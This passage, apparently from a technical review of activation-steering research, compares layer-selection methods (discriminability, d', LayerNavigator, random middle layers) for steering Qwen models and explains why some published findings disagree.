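| Qwen-3B | 64.3 | 59.1 | 62.5 | 64.9 | 62.3 | 76.4 |
| Qwen-7B | 85.2 | 85.8 | 85.5 | 85.6 | 85.9 | 85.6 |
| Qwen-32B | 82.7 | 82.4 | 83.0 | 82.8 | 83.6 | 83.5 |

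Choosing a layer by discriminability alone works worse than choosing at random in three of the five models. However, the random layers came only from the middle third of each network, which excludes many poor choices. Most of the disadvantage also comes from Qwen-3B. Across the other four models, discriminability averages 81.6 and random choice 81.2.

In Qwen-3B, random choice did better partly because, for three behaviours, it picked layer 12, where steering changed the probability by at most 0.3 points. Discriminability picked layers 21 and 22 for the same behaviours, and steering there lowered the probability by 3 to 9 points. With three layers, discriminability's averages for two behaviours fell to 51.4 and 50.1 per cent. A model that gives the same answer to every question in a balanced Yes/No test scores 50 per cent, so the vectors may have pushed the model towards one answer word.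 A lower steering strength might have avoided this.

Nguyen and colleagues report that the rescaled variant of their method beats LayerNavigator in 10 of 15 combinations of model and number of layers, ties in one and loses in four. This variant ignores the length of the paired differences, so it isn't the score in the theorem. The original score wins in seven combinations, ties in one and loses in seven. The rescaled variant gives high scores to layers where the paired differences point in many directions, which is almost the opposite of LayerNavigator's consistency.

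The rescaled variant's largest gains are also in Qwen-3B, where its first choice was the last layer for all six behaviours. If the vector is added after that layer, no later layer can combine it with the question, so apart from the final rescaling it shifts the difference between the Yes and No logits by the same amount on every question. This can still raise the average probability of the answer that matches the behaviour if the model leans towards Yes or No. Suppose the Yes logit minus the No logit is 0 on questions where Yes matches and −4 where No does. The average probability of the matching answer is then 74 per cent, and adding 2 to every difference raises it to 88 per cent. That gain would come from correcting a general preference for No, without any change in the behaviour.

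### Do the findings conflict?

Some of the disagreement is only apparent, because the studies measure different things. Braun ranked behaviours at one layer, so that result would hold even if d' were useless for ranking layers. Billa studied single-token answers, for which the direct route to the output matters most. The logit-lens measure doesn't apply to a behaviour such as sycophancy, which has no single correct token.

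Billa's probe result is also weak evidence about d', which can still distinguish layers once probe accuracy has levelled off. A probe may use any direction, whereas d' measures separation along the vector the researcher will add. A fair comparison would need d' for Billa's prompts at every layer.

The results of Hundia and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues are harder to reconcile, since discriminability and d' rank layers in the same order when computed on the same activations. However, discriminability uses standardised activations. Hundia and colleagues also tuned the steering strength at each layer, while Nguyen and colleagues fixed it at 1, so a layer could fail in their test because the strength was wrong for it. One paper measures how close the layer picked by d' comes to the best layer, while the other tests whether the layer picked by discriminability beats a random middle layer.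 The results could both be right if many middle layers are nearly as good as the best.

In most cases, direct steering tests are fast enough to use for choosing the layer. W2S-Multi, which Nguyen and colleagues include for comparison, steers at each layer in turn on 200 labelled questions per behaviour and learns which layers suit which inputs. It averaged 81.3 per cent over the five models and took an average of 16 minutes per model, compared with 78.9 per cent and 8 minutes for the original tree length. For a single behaviour, it is faster to shortlist three layers by d' and test only those.
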